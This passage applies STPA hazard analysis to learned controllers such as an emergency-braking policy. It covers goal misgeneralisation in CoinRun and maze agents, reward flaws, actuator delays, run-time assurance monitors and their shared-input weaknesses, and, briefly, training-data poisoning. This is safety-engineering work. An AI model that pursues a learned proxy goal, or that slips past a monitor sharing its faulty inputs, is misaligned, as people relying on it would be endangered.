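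The example shows that a reward can look sensible, because it penalises a collision far more than any braking, and still favour the more dangerous policy. It does not show that the policy Chae and colleagues trained was unsafe.

The category "the specified control algorithm is flawed" can help analysts find a flawed reward before training if they treat the reward as the specification. For each unsafe control action, they can check whether a policy that takes it could score higher than one that does not. They need only the reward and rough estimates of collision rates to do this. Explaining why developers chose a bad reward requires examining the development process.

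### The CoinRun experiment

A policy can also learn the wrong thing from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard demonstration, using a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Collecting the coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any.

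In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The obstacles varied from level to level, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. Langosco and colleagues then tested the trained agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

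Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but appears to pursue a different goal from the one that earned reward in training. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent does nothing sensible. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal may be more dangerous, because it can use its abilities to reach very bad outcomes.

The reward was correct in both sets of levels. In a footnote, Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two flaws by the score. A policy with a misspecified reward behaves badly but scores well, while a policy with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly. Engineers can use this to investigate a braking failure by replaying the scene in a simulator and calculating the reward for the policy's behaviour and for a safe alternative. If the unsafe behaviour scores higher, they need to change the reward. If the safe behaviour scores higher,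 the reward was right in that scene, but training did not produce a policy that followed it.

Langosco and colleagues also found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication of the original result and a similar remedy. An agent trained with coins spread across the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

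### Later work on goal misgeneralisation

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why ordinary training can leave a wrong goal in place. They consider a proxy goal, such as "go to the end of the level", that leads to the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the two goals lead to different behaviour in a fraction $\alpha$ of those situations. The argument is short:

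1. A policy that pursues the proxy goal scores as well as possible wherever the two goals agree.
2. Elsewhere it loses at most 1 point, so its average score is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible.
3. Training never finds the best policy exactly, and developers accept one within some margin $\varepsilon$ of it.
4. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, the policy with the wrong goal is good enough to pass.

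The policy that brakes for zebra crossings is an example of this, since braking for stripes was wrong in only 2% of its training scenes. Developers who accept any policy that is right 98% of the time may accept this one.

The result shows only that training can produce a wrong goal. The share of informative situations needed to prevent this varied from game to game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, the mouse learned to go to the corner unless about 10% of the levels had cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was usually on a dish, placing it away from the dish in 1% of the levels was enough to stop the mouse from learning to go to the dish. Developers therefore cannot assume that the 2% that worked in CoinRun will be enough for other tasks.

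Their proposed remedy is to train on the situations in which the policy does worst compared with what it could have achieved. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the score of policy $\pi$ in situation $\theta$, the aim is to find the policy that minimises

$$\max_\theta \left[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)\right]$$

The quantity in brackets is called regret. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is not in the corner, so the training procedure selects more of those levels. All the versions tested learned the right goal when the cheese was outside the corner in only 1% of the original levels. The strongest version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was informative. However, it used the exact best score for each level, which developers of a real system would rarely know. In the most complex game, one version that had to estimate this score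 did worse than ordinary training.

The method also assumes that developers can produce the informative situations and that the reward is correct in them. A simulator with pedestrians only at crossings would not expose the flaw in the braking policy. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another method, in which an agent keeps learning in the test levels without any reward information, and reports that the agent learned to go for the coin. This would help with a situation the developers had left out, but the car would have to learn on the road.

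To study which goals agents learn, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. Some agents had a second stage of training on a different object. Each agent was then given a choice between two objects, for 276 pairs. A single score for each object correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose.

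In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. An earlier maze agent, which Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line, favoured colour instead. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Analysts should probably not assume they can guess which feature a policy will rely on.

There is less evidence about remedies for agents built on language models. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* discusses process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a task instead of only the result. The evidence for them comes mainly from mathematical reasoning and does not show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

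### A wrong belief, a wrong rule or a wrong goal

An analyst could explain the CoinRun failure in three ways. The agent may want the coin but falsely believe that the coin is at the right-hand end. It may follow a rule, such as "keep moving right and jump over obstacles", without any goal. Or its goal may be to reach the end of the level.

In an experiment that bears on this choice, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent looking for a coin beside the wall should have stayed there or come back, but this one went through the wall and continued to the right in all 114 cases. That counts against the most natural false belief, that the coin is beside the wall, but not against others, such as "the coin is always further to the right".

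In the same experiment, the actor, which chooses the moves, and the critic, which estimates future reward, learned different substitutes for the coin. This complicates the idea of a single wrong goal. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference, but the actor went past the wall. The actor also collected somewhat more coins than it would have if they had been invisible, so it did not ignore them entirely.

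Langosco and colleagues judge whether an agent is seeking a goal by comparing how probable its path would be if it were seeking one of many possible goals with how probable it would be if it were following some fixed rule. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent with a misgeneralised goal was seeking a goal, and 0.07 for an agent that had lost its capability. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

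"Wrong goal" is the most useful of the three labels for CoinRun because it lets an analyst predict that in a new level the agent will avoid the obstacles and head for the end. It also helps the analyst ask, before training, what else the agent could aim for and still score well in every training level. But the remedy is the same under all three labels, because varying the coin's position would correct a false belief about where it is, a rule to keep moving right, or a goal of reaching the end.

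The label matters more if the agent has separate parts. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents in which one part proposes a target and another estimates whether the agent can reach it. The first part may propose a bad target, and the second may accept it because it wrongly estimates that the agent can reach it. Correcting these estimates reduces both goal misgeneralisation and capability failures. Engineers can test the two parts separately, but a wrong estimate can still make the agent pursue a wrong goal.

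### Responsibilities as a place for goals

An analyst would most naturally record a wrong goal under responsibilities, one of the six parts of Thomas's controller model. For CoinRun, the entry could be "reach the end of the level". Thomas calls responsibilities fixed if they are part of the design, dynamic if another controller assigns them during operation, and adaptive if the controller develops and changes them itself.

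A misspecified reward fits reasonably well under the fixed kind, since developers chose it and can read it. The CoinRun agent's goal fits none of the three kinds. Nobody designed or assigned it, and the agent cannot change it because its weights are frozen. "Adaptive" comes closest, but it would lead an analyst to look for changes during operation, even though the goal formed during training.

A fourth kind, a *learned* responsibility, would fill this gap. It is also useful to record both the responsibility that developers assigned to each learned controller and the one that its behaviour suggests. For the stripes policy, these would be "avoid hitting pedestrians" and "slow down at crossings". Analysts can then look for scenes in which the two lead to different commands, and engineers can add those scenes to the tests and training data.

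With this addition, responsibilities give goals a place in the taxonomy and prompt analysts to look for wrong ones. However, they do not clearly separate goals from the control algorithm. "Slow down at crossings" could be a goal or a rule in the algorithm, and the policy's behaviour may not show which.

### Three kinds of change over time

The handbook's last sub-case is an algorithm that becomes inadequate "due to changes or degradation". Weights do not wear out, but a learned controller can become inadequate when the world changes, when its own learning alters it, or when its developers release a new version. Leveson's 2004 outline is more specific because it lists both process changes and "incorrect modification or adaptation", a phrase Thomas keeps in his control-loop diagram.

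| Case | 2004 outline | 2018 handbook | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frozen policy meets a changed world | Process changes | Inadequate over time | Monitor the assumptions made in training |
| A policy learns in use | Incorrect adaptation | Inadequate over time | Limit what it can learn |
| A retrained version loses an earlier behaviour | Incorrect modification | Inadequate over time | Compare the versions scene by scene |

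The older wording separates the three cases, and they need different remedies.

When the world changes, a frozen policy becomes outdated much like any other controller. The late-braking policy starts to brake 15 metres from a pedestrian and stops after 10 metres. If the manufacturer fits a heavier battery and the same command slows the car at 4 m/s² instead of 5, stopping takes 12.5 metres, which halves the margin. On a wet road, where the car slows at 3 m/s², stopping takes 16.7 metres and the car hits the pedestrian. The category works as well here as for hand-written software, and engineers can measure the car's actual deceleration and retrain the policy when that deceleration falls.

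### Policies that learn in use

In the 2004 outline, maintainers modify automated controllers, while people adapt naturally. A policy that keeps learning is an automated controller that adapts the way a person does. Suppose a car brakes when it estimates the probability of a pedestrian in its path at more than 0.01. Whenever the driver overrides the brakes by pressing the accelerator, the car treats this as a sign that braking was unnecessary and raises the threshold by 1%. After 100 overrides, the threshold is

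$$0.01 \times 1.01^{100} \approx 0.027$$

The car now fails to respond to risks nearly three times as large as before, although no single update made much difference. The driver may not have seen the pedestrian in some of the overrides.

An analyst who draws only the braking loop will probably miss this, because the updates come from outside it. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, suggest drawing two loops. The managed system does the work, and a managing system observes it and changes its settings. The managing system is then a controller with its own unsafe control actions. In the car, one would be "The learning routine raises the threshold when the driver overrode the brakes by mistake."

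Diemert and Weber classify adaptations by how much engineers can check in advance:

- **Type 0:** The adaptation does not affect any safety-critical function.
- **Type I:** The system selects from a fixed set of options that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions.
- **Type II:** The options are fixed, but some are safe only in certain conditions, which the system has to check before it applies them.
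- **Type III:** Engineers cannot list the options or show that they are safe in advance, so the system has to assess each one while it runs.

A network that updates its weights on the road belongs to Type III, since every update produces a policy that nobody has tested. For this type, analysts also have to consider whether the system could switch too late to a fail-safe configuration, which in a car might be the last version that engineers tested. Engineers can choose an easier type, Type II, by having the car select from separate frozen policies for dry, wet and icy roads. The main danger is then that the car misidentifies the road conditions.

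The method also represents goals explicitly, because the managing system stores the objectives that guide its changes. For Type III, analysts consider whether these objectives are outdated or conflicting. In one of Diemert and Weber's scenarios, interference forces a wireless security network to find a new configuration. Its goals conflict, so it cannot choose a configuration, and an incident goes unreported.

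Diemert and Weber applied the method to this network, a water heater and an underwater vehicle. For the vehicle, they found 45 unsafe control actions and 60 loss scenarios. This shows that analysts can use the method, but Diemert and Weber did the analyses themselves and did not compare the results with those of ordinary STPA. The three systems also adapt settings such as speed or network configuration, which are much easier to interpret than a neural network's weights.

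### Retrained policies

When programmers modify hand-written software, they can see which lines they changed and focus their tests on the functions that use them. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so the network may improve in one situation and get worse in another. Machine-learning researchers call the loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

An overall score can hide such losses. Suppose the old version of a braking policy fails in 20 of 1,000 test scenes and the new version fails in 12. The new version may have corrected 17 of the old failures and introduced nine new ones. If those nine all involve children, the new version could be more dangerous even though it fails less often. Engineers therefore need to compare the two versions scene by scene, and the list of unsafe control actions can help them choose the scenes.

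Retraining can also fail to remove unwanted behaviour. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents still placed some value on features learned in the first stage of training after the second stage, even when the new goal did not include them. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained to find a red cross and then a black cross may mostly learn to look for crosses.

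This suggests a risk for the policy that brakes at zebra crossings. If developers retrain it on pedestrians away from crossings, it may learn to brake for them but still give too much weight to stripes. If most of the new scenes also contain crossings, it may learn little about pedestrians at all. The evidence comes from one type of network in simple mazes, with one training run for each sequence of goals, so it may not apply to driving. Developers can check for both problems by testing the retrained policy on empty crossings and on pedestrians away from crossings.

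## Actuator operation and the control path

In the emergency braking car, the control path consists of the wiring that carries the policy's command, the brake unit, and the hoses that take pressure to the wheels. Leveson and Thomas list seven ways in which a control path can go wrong:

| Group | Sub-case | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not executed | The actuator does not receive the command | A connector has corroded |
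| Not executed | The actuator receives the command but does not respond | The brake unit has lost power |
| Not executed | The actuator responds but the process receives nothing | A hose has burst |
| Badly executed | The actuator receives the command late or altered | A busy data network delays the command |
| Badly executed | The actuator responds inadequately | A worn brake unit builds up pressure slowly |
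| Badly executed | The process receives the action improperly | Pressure reaches only the front wheels |
| Badly executed | The actuator acts without a command | A stuck valve applies the brakes on an empty road |

Flaws in actuator operation and the control path, which correspond to Thomas's Class 3, should need less change for learned controllers than any other category. A corroded connector blocks a strong braking command whether a neural network or a hand-written rule produced it, and a mechanic can find the corrosion without knowing which one did.

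One boundary of this category is unclear, even for conventional controllers. Leveson and Thomas assign an actuator's loss of power to the control path but low hydraulic pressure to the controlled process (Class 4), although a brake may need both power and hydraulic pressure to work.

Most remedies also transfer to learning-based controllers. Engineers can duplicate the wiring or add a sensor that confirms brake pressure. A learned policy can compensate for low pressure by braking earlier, but only if it receives the pressure reading and has trained with weak brakes.

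### A braking delay learned in simulation

Suppose developers train the braking policy in a simulator where the brakes begin to act 0.1 seconds after a command. On the real car they take 0.3 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the car therefore travels further before braking begins:

$$20 \times (0.3 - 0.1) = 4 \text{ metres}$$

Full braking at 8 m/s² stops the car in another 25 metres. If the policy learned to stop three metres short of a pedestrian, it gives the command at 25 + 2 + 3 = 30 metres. On the road, the car uses up six of those metres before it starts to slow down. It has 24 metres left for braking and hits the pedestrian at

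$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 24} = 4 \text{ metres per second}$$

The detector reported the right position throughout, and the policy was already commanding full braking, so it could not make up the lost distance.

Whether the flaw lies in the actuator or the process model depends on what the brake was supposed to do:

| Specified delay | Flaw | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | The actuator responds inadequately | Repair the brake |
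| 0.3 seconds | The process model is wrong | Correct the simulator and retrain |
| None | Nobody set a requirement for the delay | Set a limit, then test the brake and the simulator against it |

If the brake works as designed, the flaw is in the process model. With a brake that takes 0.3 seconds to respond, the policy should have given the command at 34 metres, so its command at 30 metres was too late and counts as an unsafe control action. If wear has slowed the brake, the command was on time and the control path failed.

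An analyst can look in the simulator's settings for the delay, strength and speed of response assumed for each actuator, and ask who measured those values on the real hardware.

Developers sometimes account for actuator delay in training. *Hovering Flight of Soft-Actuated Insect-Scale Micro Aerial Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes tiny flying robots whose actions take effect several time steps late. The training method shifts the pairing of states and actions in the demonstrations so that the policy allows for the delay. This works only while the actuators remain as slow as the developers assumed.

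### The gap between simulated and real actuators

The simulation-to-reality gap is the loss of performance when a policy moves from a simulator to hardware. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) attributes it to mismatches in dynamics, actuation, sensing, computation and the surroundings. Several recent experiments isolate the effect of actuators.

*DRL-Based Pose Control for Double-Ackermann Robots Under Actuation Uncertainties* (2026) describes a policy trained in a simulator where the robot reached any commanded speed instantly. The policy succeeded in up to 100% of trials there, but in a more realistic simulator it succeeded in only 45% at a 15 cm tolerance and 25% at 10 cm. Training with acceleration limits significantly improved the transfer.

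On a real one-eighth-scale racing car, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, modelled the steering as

$$\dot{\delta}(t) = \frac{1}{T_\delta}\big(\delta_{\text{ref}}(t) - \delta(t)\big)$$

where $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the commanded angle, $\delta$ is the actual angle, and a larger $T_\delta$ means slower steering. A policy that trained without this lag drove significantly slower on the real track. The one that trained with it started to steer earlier.

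Actuators may not be the largest part of the gap between simulated and real driving. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared a small car with its simulated twin and found that differences in perception changed the car's behavior more than differences in actuation did. But their car drove on indoor tracks, and at higher speeds a car travels farther during the same delay.

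Measuring the hardware can make a process model more accurate, but the model can still become inaccurate within one drive. *Race to Recovery* (2026) describes fitting 29 simulator parameters, including steering and speed lag, to recorded driving. This narrowed the gap between the simulator and the real car but did not close it, partly because the car's behaviour changes with battery level and tyre wear.

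The actuator model in a simulator can also be learned. For a table-game robot, *KlaskTron* (2026) reports training a network on 12.5 minutes of motor data to predict the next velocity from the last ten time steps. The network learns the motor's delay from this history, which covers 0.2 seconds at 50 steps a second. That would be too short to show the brake's full 0.3-second delay, so an analyst has to examine the actuator model as well as the policy.

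Another approach is to vary the delay at random during training. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a robot experiment from 2018 in which the success rate fell from 0.89 to 0.29 without this variation. The drawback is that the policy becomes more cautious. If the braking policy trains on delays from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds and cannot tell which delay it faces, it must always brake early enough for the longest one. Czechmanowski and colleagues saw a similar effect with tyre grip, where more variation in training tended to keep the car on the track better but made its laps slower.

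### Making the actuator match the simulator

Engineers can also leave the policy alone and change how the hardware responds. Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, list the effects that simulators tend to simplify, including friction, play in the gears, flexible parts, saturation and delay. They put a conventional controller at each joint to make the motor follow the simple equation that the simulator uses:

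$$I\ddot{\theta} = K_p(\bar{\theta} - \theta) - D\dot{\theta} + f$$

Here $\bar{\theta}$ is the angle that the policy requests, $\theta$ is the actual angle, $I$ is inertia, $K_p$ and $D$ set the stiffness and damping, and $f$ is any outside torque. One part of the joint controller calculates the motor command that should produce this motion. Another corrects the remaining error, and a third estimates and cancels disturbances such as friction.

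On a seven-jointed arm tracing a figure of eight, the new method reduced the average distance between the real and simulated paths from 37 mm with the motors' factory controller to 1.3 mm. A simpler, hand-tuned controller achieved 4.7 mm, so much of the improvement over the factory controller did not require the new method. The method was also used to run policies on a wheeled robot and a walking humanoid without retraining.

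This remedy works even if the flaw is in the process model, because it makes the model's false assumption true. So a successful repair to the actuator is not evidence that the actuator was at fault. The method also cannot make an actuator exceed its physical limits. If the brake needs 0.3 seconds to build up pressure, no joint controller can make it respond in 0.1 seconds.

### Commands that damage or saturate an actuator

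An actuator can wear out if commands change too often. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) report in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that learned controllers often produce erratic, high-frequency commands that cause this wear and waste energy. In their tests, smoothing the commands reduced the switching of heating and ventilation equipment by 60%. According to *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026), oscillating commands can also cause safety problems in severe cases.

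If the emergency braking policy alternates between strong braking and none at every 0.1-second step, it puts the brake valve through five cycles a second, or 18,000 an hour. A valve designed for a million cycles would reach that number after about 56 hours of this switching.

The handbook's entry for actuators that degrade over time covers a worn valve, but it does not point analysts to the policy whose commands wore it out. The search for unsafe control actions may also miss the problem, because each command can be harmless on its own. Analysts should also ask which patterns of acceptable commands could damage the actuator.

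Developers usually respond by adding a penalty to the reward. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) compares two penalties for a change from action $a_{t-1}$ to action $a_t$:

$$|a_t - a_{t-1}| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\big(1 + |a_t - a_{t-1}|\big)$$

A linear penalty on changes in the control command treats one change of 1.0 the same as ten changes of 0.1. A logarithmic penalty, ln(1 + x) for a change of size x, gives the single large change 0.69 and the ten small ones 0.95 in total. The logarithmic penalty suits an emergency brake better because the brake needs one large change at the right moment. Either penalty can still raise the relative reward for late or gentle braking, so a term added to fix an actuator problem can introduce a flaw in the reward.

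*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reduces this conflict by increasing the penalty gradually, so that the policy learns the task before it learns to be smooth. Engineers can also apply a rate limit to the policy's output commands, but if the policy was trained without that limit, it adds another difference between the simulator and the hardware.

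An actuator saturates when a command exceeds what it can deliver. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this on a four-legged robot. A motor has less voltage available for producing torque when it spins fast, but a simplified simulator allowed full torque at every speed. The policy learned to rely on torque that the real motors could not produce.

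In a second simulator with realistic limits, that policy reached 11.0 metres per second, and the robot pitched and rolled about 21% more, by the paper's measure, than with a policy trained on the accurate motor model. The policy trained on the accurate model reached 12.4 metres per second in simulation and 11.65 outdoors, or 94% of its simulated speed. Three earlier methods listed in the paper reached between 61% and 91% of their simulated speeds outdoors, although on different robots and in different tests.

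A saturated motor fits the entry for an actuator that responds inadequately, but these motors met their specifications. As with the slow brake, the flaw is in the policy's learned assumptions about how the actuator responds.

### Inference delay

The car keeps moving while the network calculates its output. Suppose the brake does respond in 0.1 seconds, but the car's processor takes 0.2 seconds longer to run the policy than the simulator allowed. The car again travels four extra metres and hits the pedestrian at the same speed. A faster brake might compensate, but the controller sent the command late, so the flaw is in the controller and fits best under a flawed implementation of the control algorithm.

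If the detector is the slow part, the same 0.2 seconds is a delay in feedback. Engineers can separate the cases by recording four times:

- when the camera takes the image
- when the detector outputs a position
- when the policy outputs a command
- when the brake pressure rises

An end-to-end policy has no second timestamp to record, so its whole calculation counts as controller delay. Testers who measure only the total time from image to braking cannot assign the delay to any category.

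*SWIFT* (2026) describes a test for the effect in a driving simulator. Each decision uses the images available at time $t_0$, but the command takes effect only at $t_0 + d$. Until then, the car keeps its previous throttle, steering and brake settings. With $d$ at 100 milliseconds, close to the planner's own delay of 109.9 milliseconds, performance fell only modestly, and the car completed 52% of its routes successfully. The test also used delays of 500 and 1,000 milliseconds. Because each new decision waits for the previous command to take effect, a longer delay also means fewer decisions, and the test does not separate the effect of the delay from the effect of deciding less often.

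Delays can also combine with other errors. Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, argue that racing controllers often fail abruptly on real cars because inaccurate dynamics, late state estimates and slow execution interact. A scenario with only one of these problems may look harmless.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance adds a monitor that checks a controller's commands during operation and replaces unsafe ones. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* applies STPA to this arrangement in a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning steers an aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. A safety pilot on board can take over at any time.

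The network sends commands for pitch, roll, yaw and speed to the monitor, which passes on a safe version to a control selector. The selector sends either this version or the safety pilot's commands to the aircraft. A separate envelope monitor tracks quantities such as airspeed and angle of attack, and switches control to the pilot if they exceed set limits.

The run-time monitor keeps the aircraft a minimum distance from the lead and inside the permitted airspace. It chooses the command $u$ closest to the network's command $u_{\text{des}}$ that satisfies every safety constraint:

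$$\min_u \|u_{\text{des}} - u\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot{h}_i + \alpha(h_i) \geq 0 \text{ for every } i$$

Each $h_i$ is a safety margin, $\dot{h}_i$ is its rate of change under $u$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. If $\alpha(h) = 0.1h$, a margin of 500 metres may shrink by up to 50 metres per second, but a margin of 50 metres by only five. The margin has to account for speed, because an aircraft can still be far enough away but closing too fast to avoid a collision.

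The analysis covers six hazards, among them loss of separation, loss of control and leaving the permitted airspace. Its unsafe control actions include:

| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The network commands an unsafe manoeuvre | Training ignored the safety constraints | Penalise unsafe behaviour in training, or train with the monitor |
| The network's command is early or late | The network is out of step with the monitor | Use a common clock |
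| The monitor sends an unsafe command | The aircraft is outside the monitor's design range | Cover the whole permitted flight envelope |
| The monitor sends an unsafe command | It uses feet per second where the selector expects knots | Use the expected units |
| The monitor's command is late | The calculation overruns its time slot | Finish within part of the slot |
| The monitor sends no safe command | No safe command exists | Alert the pilot |
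| The monitor sends no safe command | The crew switch it back on during a violation | Check for violations and warn the crew first |

The tables contain five requirements for the network's output and 16 for the monitor's. They list a single cause for an unsafe command from the network, which is training that did not account for the constraints. They list separate causes for an unsafe command from the monitor, covering its inputs, calculation, transmission and units. STPA's usual prompts work well on the monitor because engineers design it, but they add little about why the network might issue an unsafe command.

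The analysis led to design changes before anyone built the system, including extra feedback signals and a check that the aircraft starts far enough from its boundaries. However, its requirements were still at an early stage, and there was no comparison with another method.

The monitor also adds new flaws. It can miss an unsafe command or replace a safe one, and the study leaves the acceptable rates of both errors to later design. Sensor noise near a limit can make the envelope monitor hand over control unnecessarily. If the network stops sending commands, the monitor must base its response on the last one it received. This creates another risk, because in the braking car that command might be "no braking" from just before a pedestrian appeared.

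A more serious problem is that the network and both monitors receive the same position reports, so one wrong report can cause errors in all three. The study relies on the safety pilot, who can look out of the window, as an independent check. If a monitor in the braking car took its positions from the pedestrian detector, it would miss the same pedestrians as the policy, so it would need another source, such as radar.

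A monitor also changes the control path that the policy learned to use. If the policy was trained without the monitor, its commands were never altered on the way to the actuator during training. *Have Leash* therefore includes a plan to test networks trained with and without the monitor.

Unlike retraining, a monitor lets engineers write in the measured braking delay of 0.3 seconds, check it against the brake, and change it when the brake changes. With that delay included, the monitor will command full braking at 34 metres even if the policy waits until 30.

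## Flaws that enter through data and training

Suppose a pedestrian detector misses people carrying umbrellas because its training images contained none. An analyst examining the car's operating loop can record a feedback flaw at the detector. But the developers chose the images before anyone drove the car, and a diagram of that loop shows neither the developers nor the images. The analyst could add new categories of control flaw, such as "bad training data", or draw a second control loop for development and apply the existing categories to it.

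Leveson's theory can already accommodate a development loop. Her 2004 paper shows two hierarchies of control, one for developing a system and one for operating it. In each, instructions pass down and reports pass up. Between the hierarchies, manufacturers tell operators which conditions their safety analysis assumed, and operators report how the system performs.

### The development loop

For the pedestrian detector, the development loop has these parts:

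| Part of the loop | In development |
|---|---|
| Controller | The developers |
| Process model | Their beliefs about the detector and the roads where cars will use it |
| Control algorithm | Their procedures, including the rule for when to release a version |
| Commands | Their choices of data, training objective and settings, and the decision to release |
| Control path | The annotators, software and computers that carry out those choices |
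| Controlled process | The detector |
| Feedback | Test results and, later, reports from cars in use |

The detector gives feedback to the braking policy in the driving loop and is the controlled process in the development loop. STAMP allows a component to have different roles in different loops. For example, a pilot controls an aircraft and is controlled by an airline.

Analysts can write unsafe control actions for developers in the usual form:

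- **UCA-D1:** The developers release the detector when it misses too many pedestrians at night. [H-1]

Thomas's four scenario classes then suggest how this could happen, or how the cars could end up in the same state without it:

| Class | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Controller behaviour | The tests reveal the misses at night, but the release rule uses only the average over all images. |
| Feedback | The test images include hardly any night scenes. |
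| Control execution | The developers reject this version, but a technician installs it by mistake. |
| Process behaviour | The cars receive a good version, but a supplier has changed the camera, and the detector now misses as many people as the rejected version did. |

None of these scenarios needs a new category. The argument that the four classes are exhaustive also applies to development, provided the analyst has identified the hazard and drawn the loop correctly.

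An analyst is more likely to think of flaws in data and training if the development loop shows the individual steps. A single arrow labelled "train the detector" is unlikely to make anyone think of the annotators. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes a more detailed alternative based on HAZOP, an older method that, like CV-HAZOP, uses guide words. The alternative has a separate level for the machine-learning lifecycle, where analysts examine steps such as data collection. In its examples, the paper traces low accuracy to labelling mistakes, missing data and incomplete data. It also considers data poisoning, in which an attacker contaminates the training data, and suggests checking where the data came from. All of these causes fit the development loop.

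### Bad labels and unrepresentative tests

Annotators label the pedestrians in each image used to train a detector. Suppose the developers ask for a label on every pedestrian, but the annotators overlook people partly hidden by parked cars. The developers gave the right instruction and the annotators did not carry it out, so the flaw is in the control path. If the developers had told the annotators to skip partly hidden people, the flaw would be in the behaviour of the controller, which here is the developers.

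There is also a feedback flaw if the same annotators label the test images. Suppose those images contain 1,000 pedestrians, and the annotators overlook 100 who are partly hidden. The detector finds 855 of the 900 labelled pedestrians and none of the others:

| | Missed | Total | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reported by the test | 45 | 900 | 5% |
| True | 145 | 1,000 | 14.5% |

The detector appears to meet a 7% limit like SMIRK's, but it misses twice as many people as the limit allows. A better detector that found the hidden people could score worse, because the test would count those detections as false. Developers could expose the problem by asking a second team to label the test images independently.

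A test with perfect labels can still mislead developers if its images differ from the conditions of use. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night. Night scenes contain 2% of the pedestrians in the test but 30% of those that cars meet on the road. The miss rates are then

$$\text{in the test: } 0.98 \times 2\% + 0.02 \times 20\% \approx 2.4\%$$

$$\text{on the road: } 0.70 \times 2\% + 0.30 \times 20\% = 7.4\%$$

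In the handbook's terms, the test is a sensor that cannot measure the information the controller needs. Estimating the miss rate separately for each condition would again reveal the problem.

### Poor rewards and wrong settings

Developers choose the reward for a braking policy, so a reward that favours late braking is a flaw in their behaviour as controllers. The operating loop already covers this flaw under the control algorithm, and the development loop helps explain why it arose. For example, the developers may have copied the reward from a project on dry roads, or never estimated how often each way of braking leads to a collision.

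A hyperparameter is a setting that developers choose for the training procedure, unlike the network's parameters, which training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, one hyperparameter is the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The policy learns to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps from now. If the policy acts every 0.1 seconds, a collision three seconds away is 30 steps ahead. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 100 points for that collision counts as about 74 points now. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts as about 4, so the policy may learn to delay braking until it is too late.

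If the developers chose a discount factor of 0.9 because they misunderstood its effect, their process model was wrong. If they chose 0.99 but someone typed 0.9 into the settings file, the control path was at fault. Another analyst might call either case a poor reward, because the discount factor changes which behaviour scores highest. The categories don't fully separate these flaws, but recording who chose the value and who entered it would show the developers what to correct.

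### What developers cannot command

In the CoinRun experiment, the developers gave the right reward and the training software used it, but the agent learned the wrong goal. An analyst of the development loop would class this as process behaviour, because the controlled process responded wrongly to a correct command. If the developers tested only levels with the coin in its usual place, there was also a feedback flaw. Both labels are accurate, but "process behaviour" does not explain why the agent learned that goal.

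In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three learned systems. They drew the system boundaries around development and use instead of around the model, reasoning that developers control the data and the design but not what the model learns.

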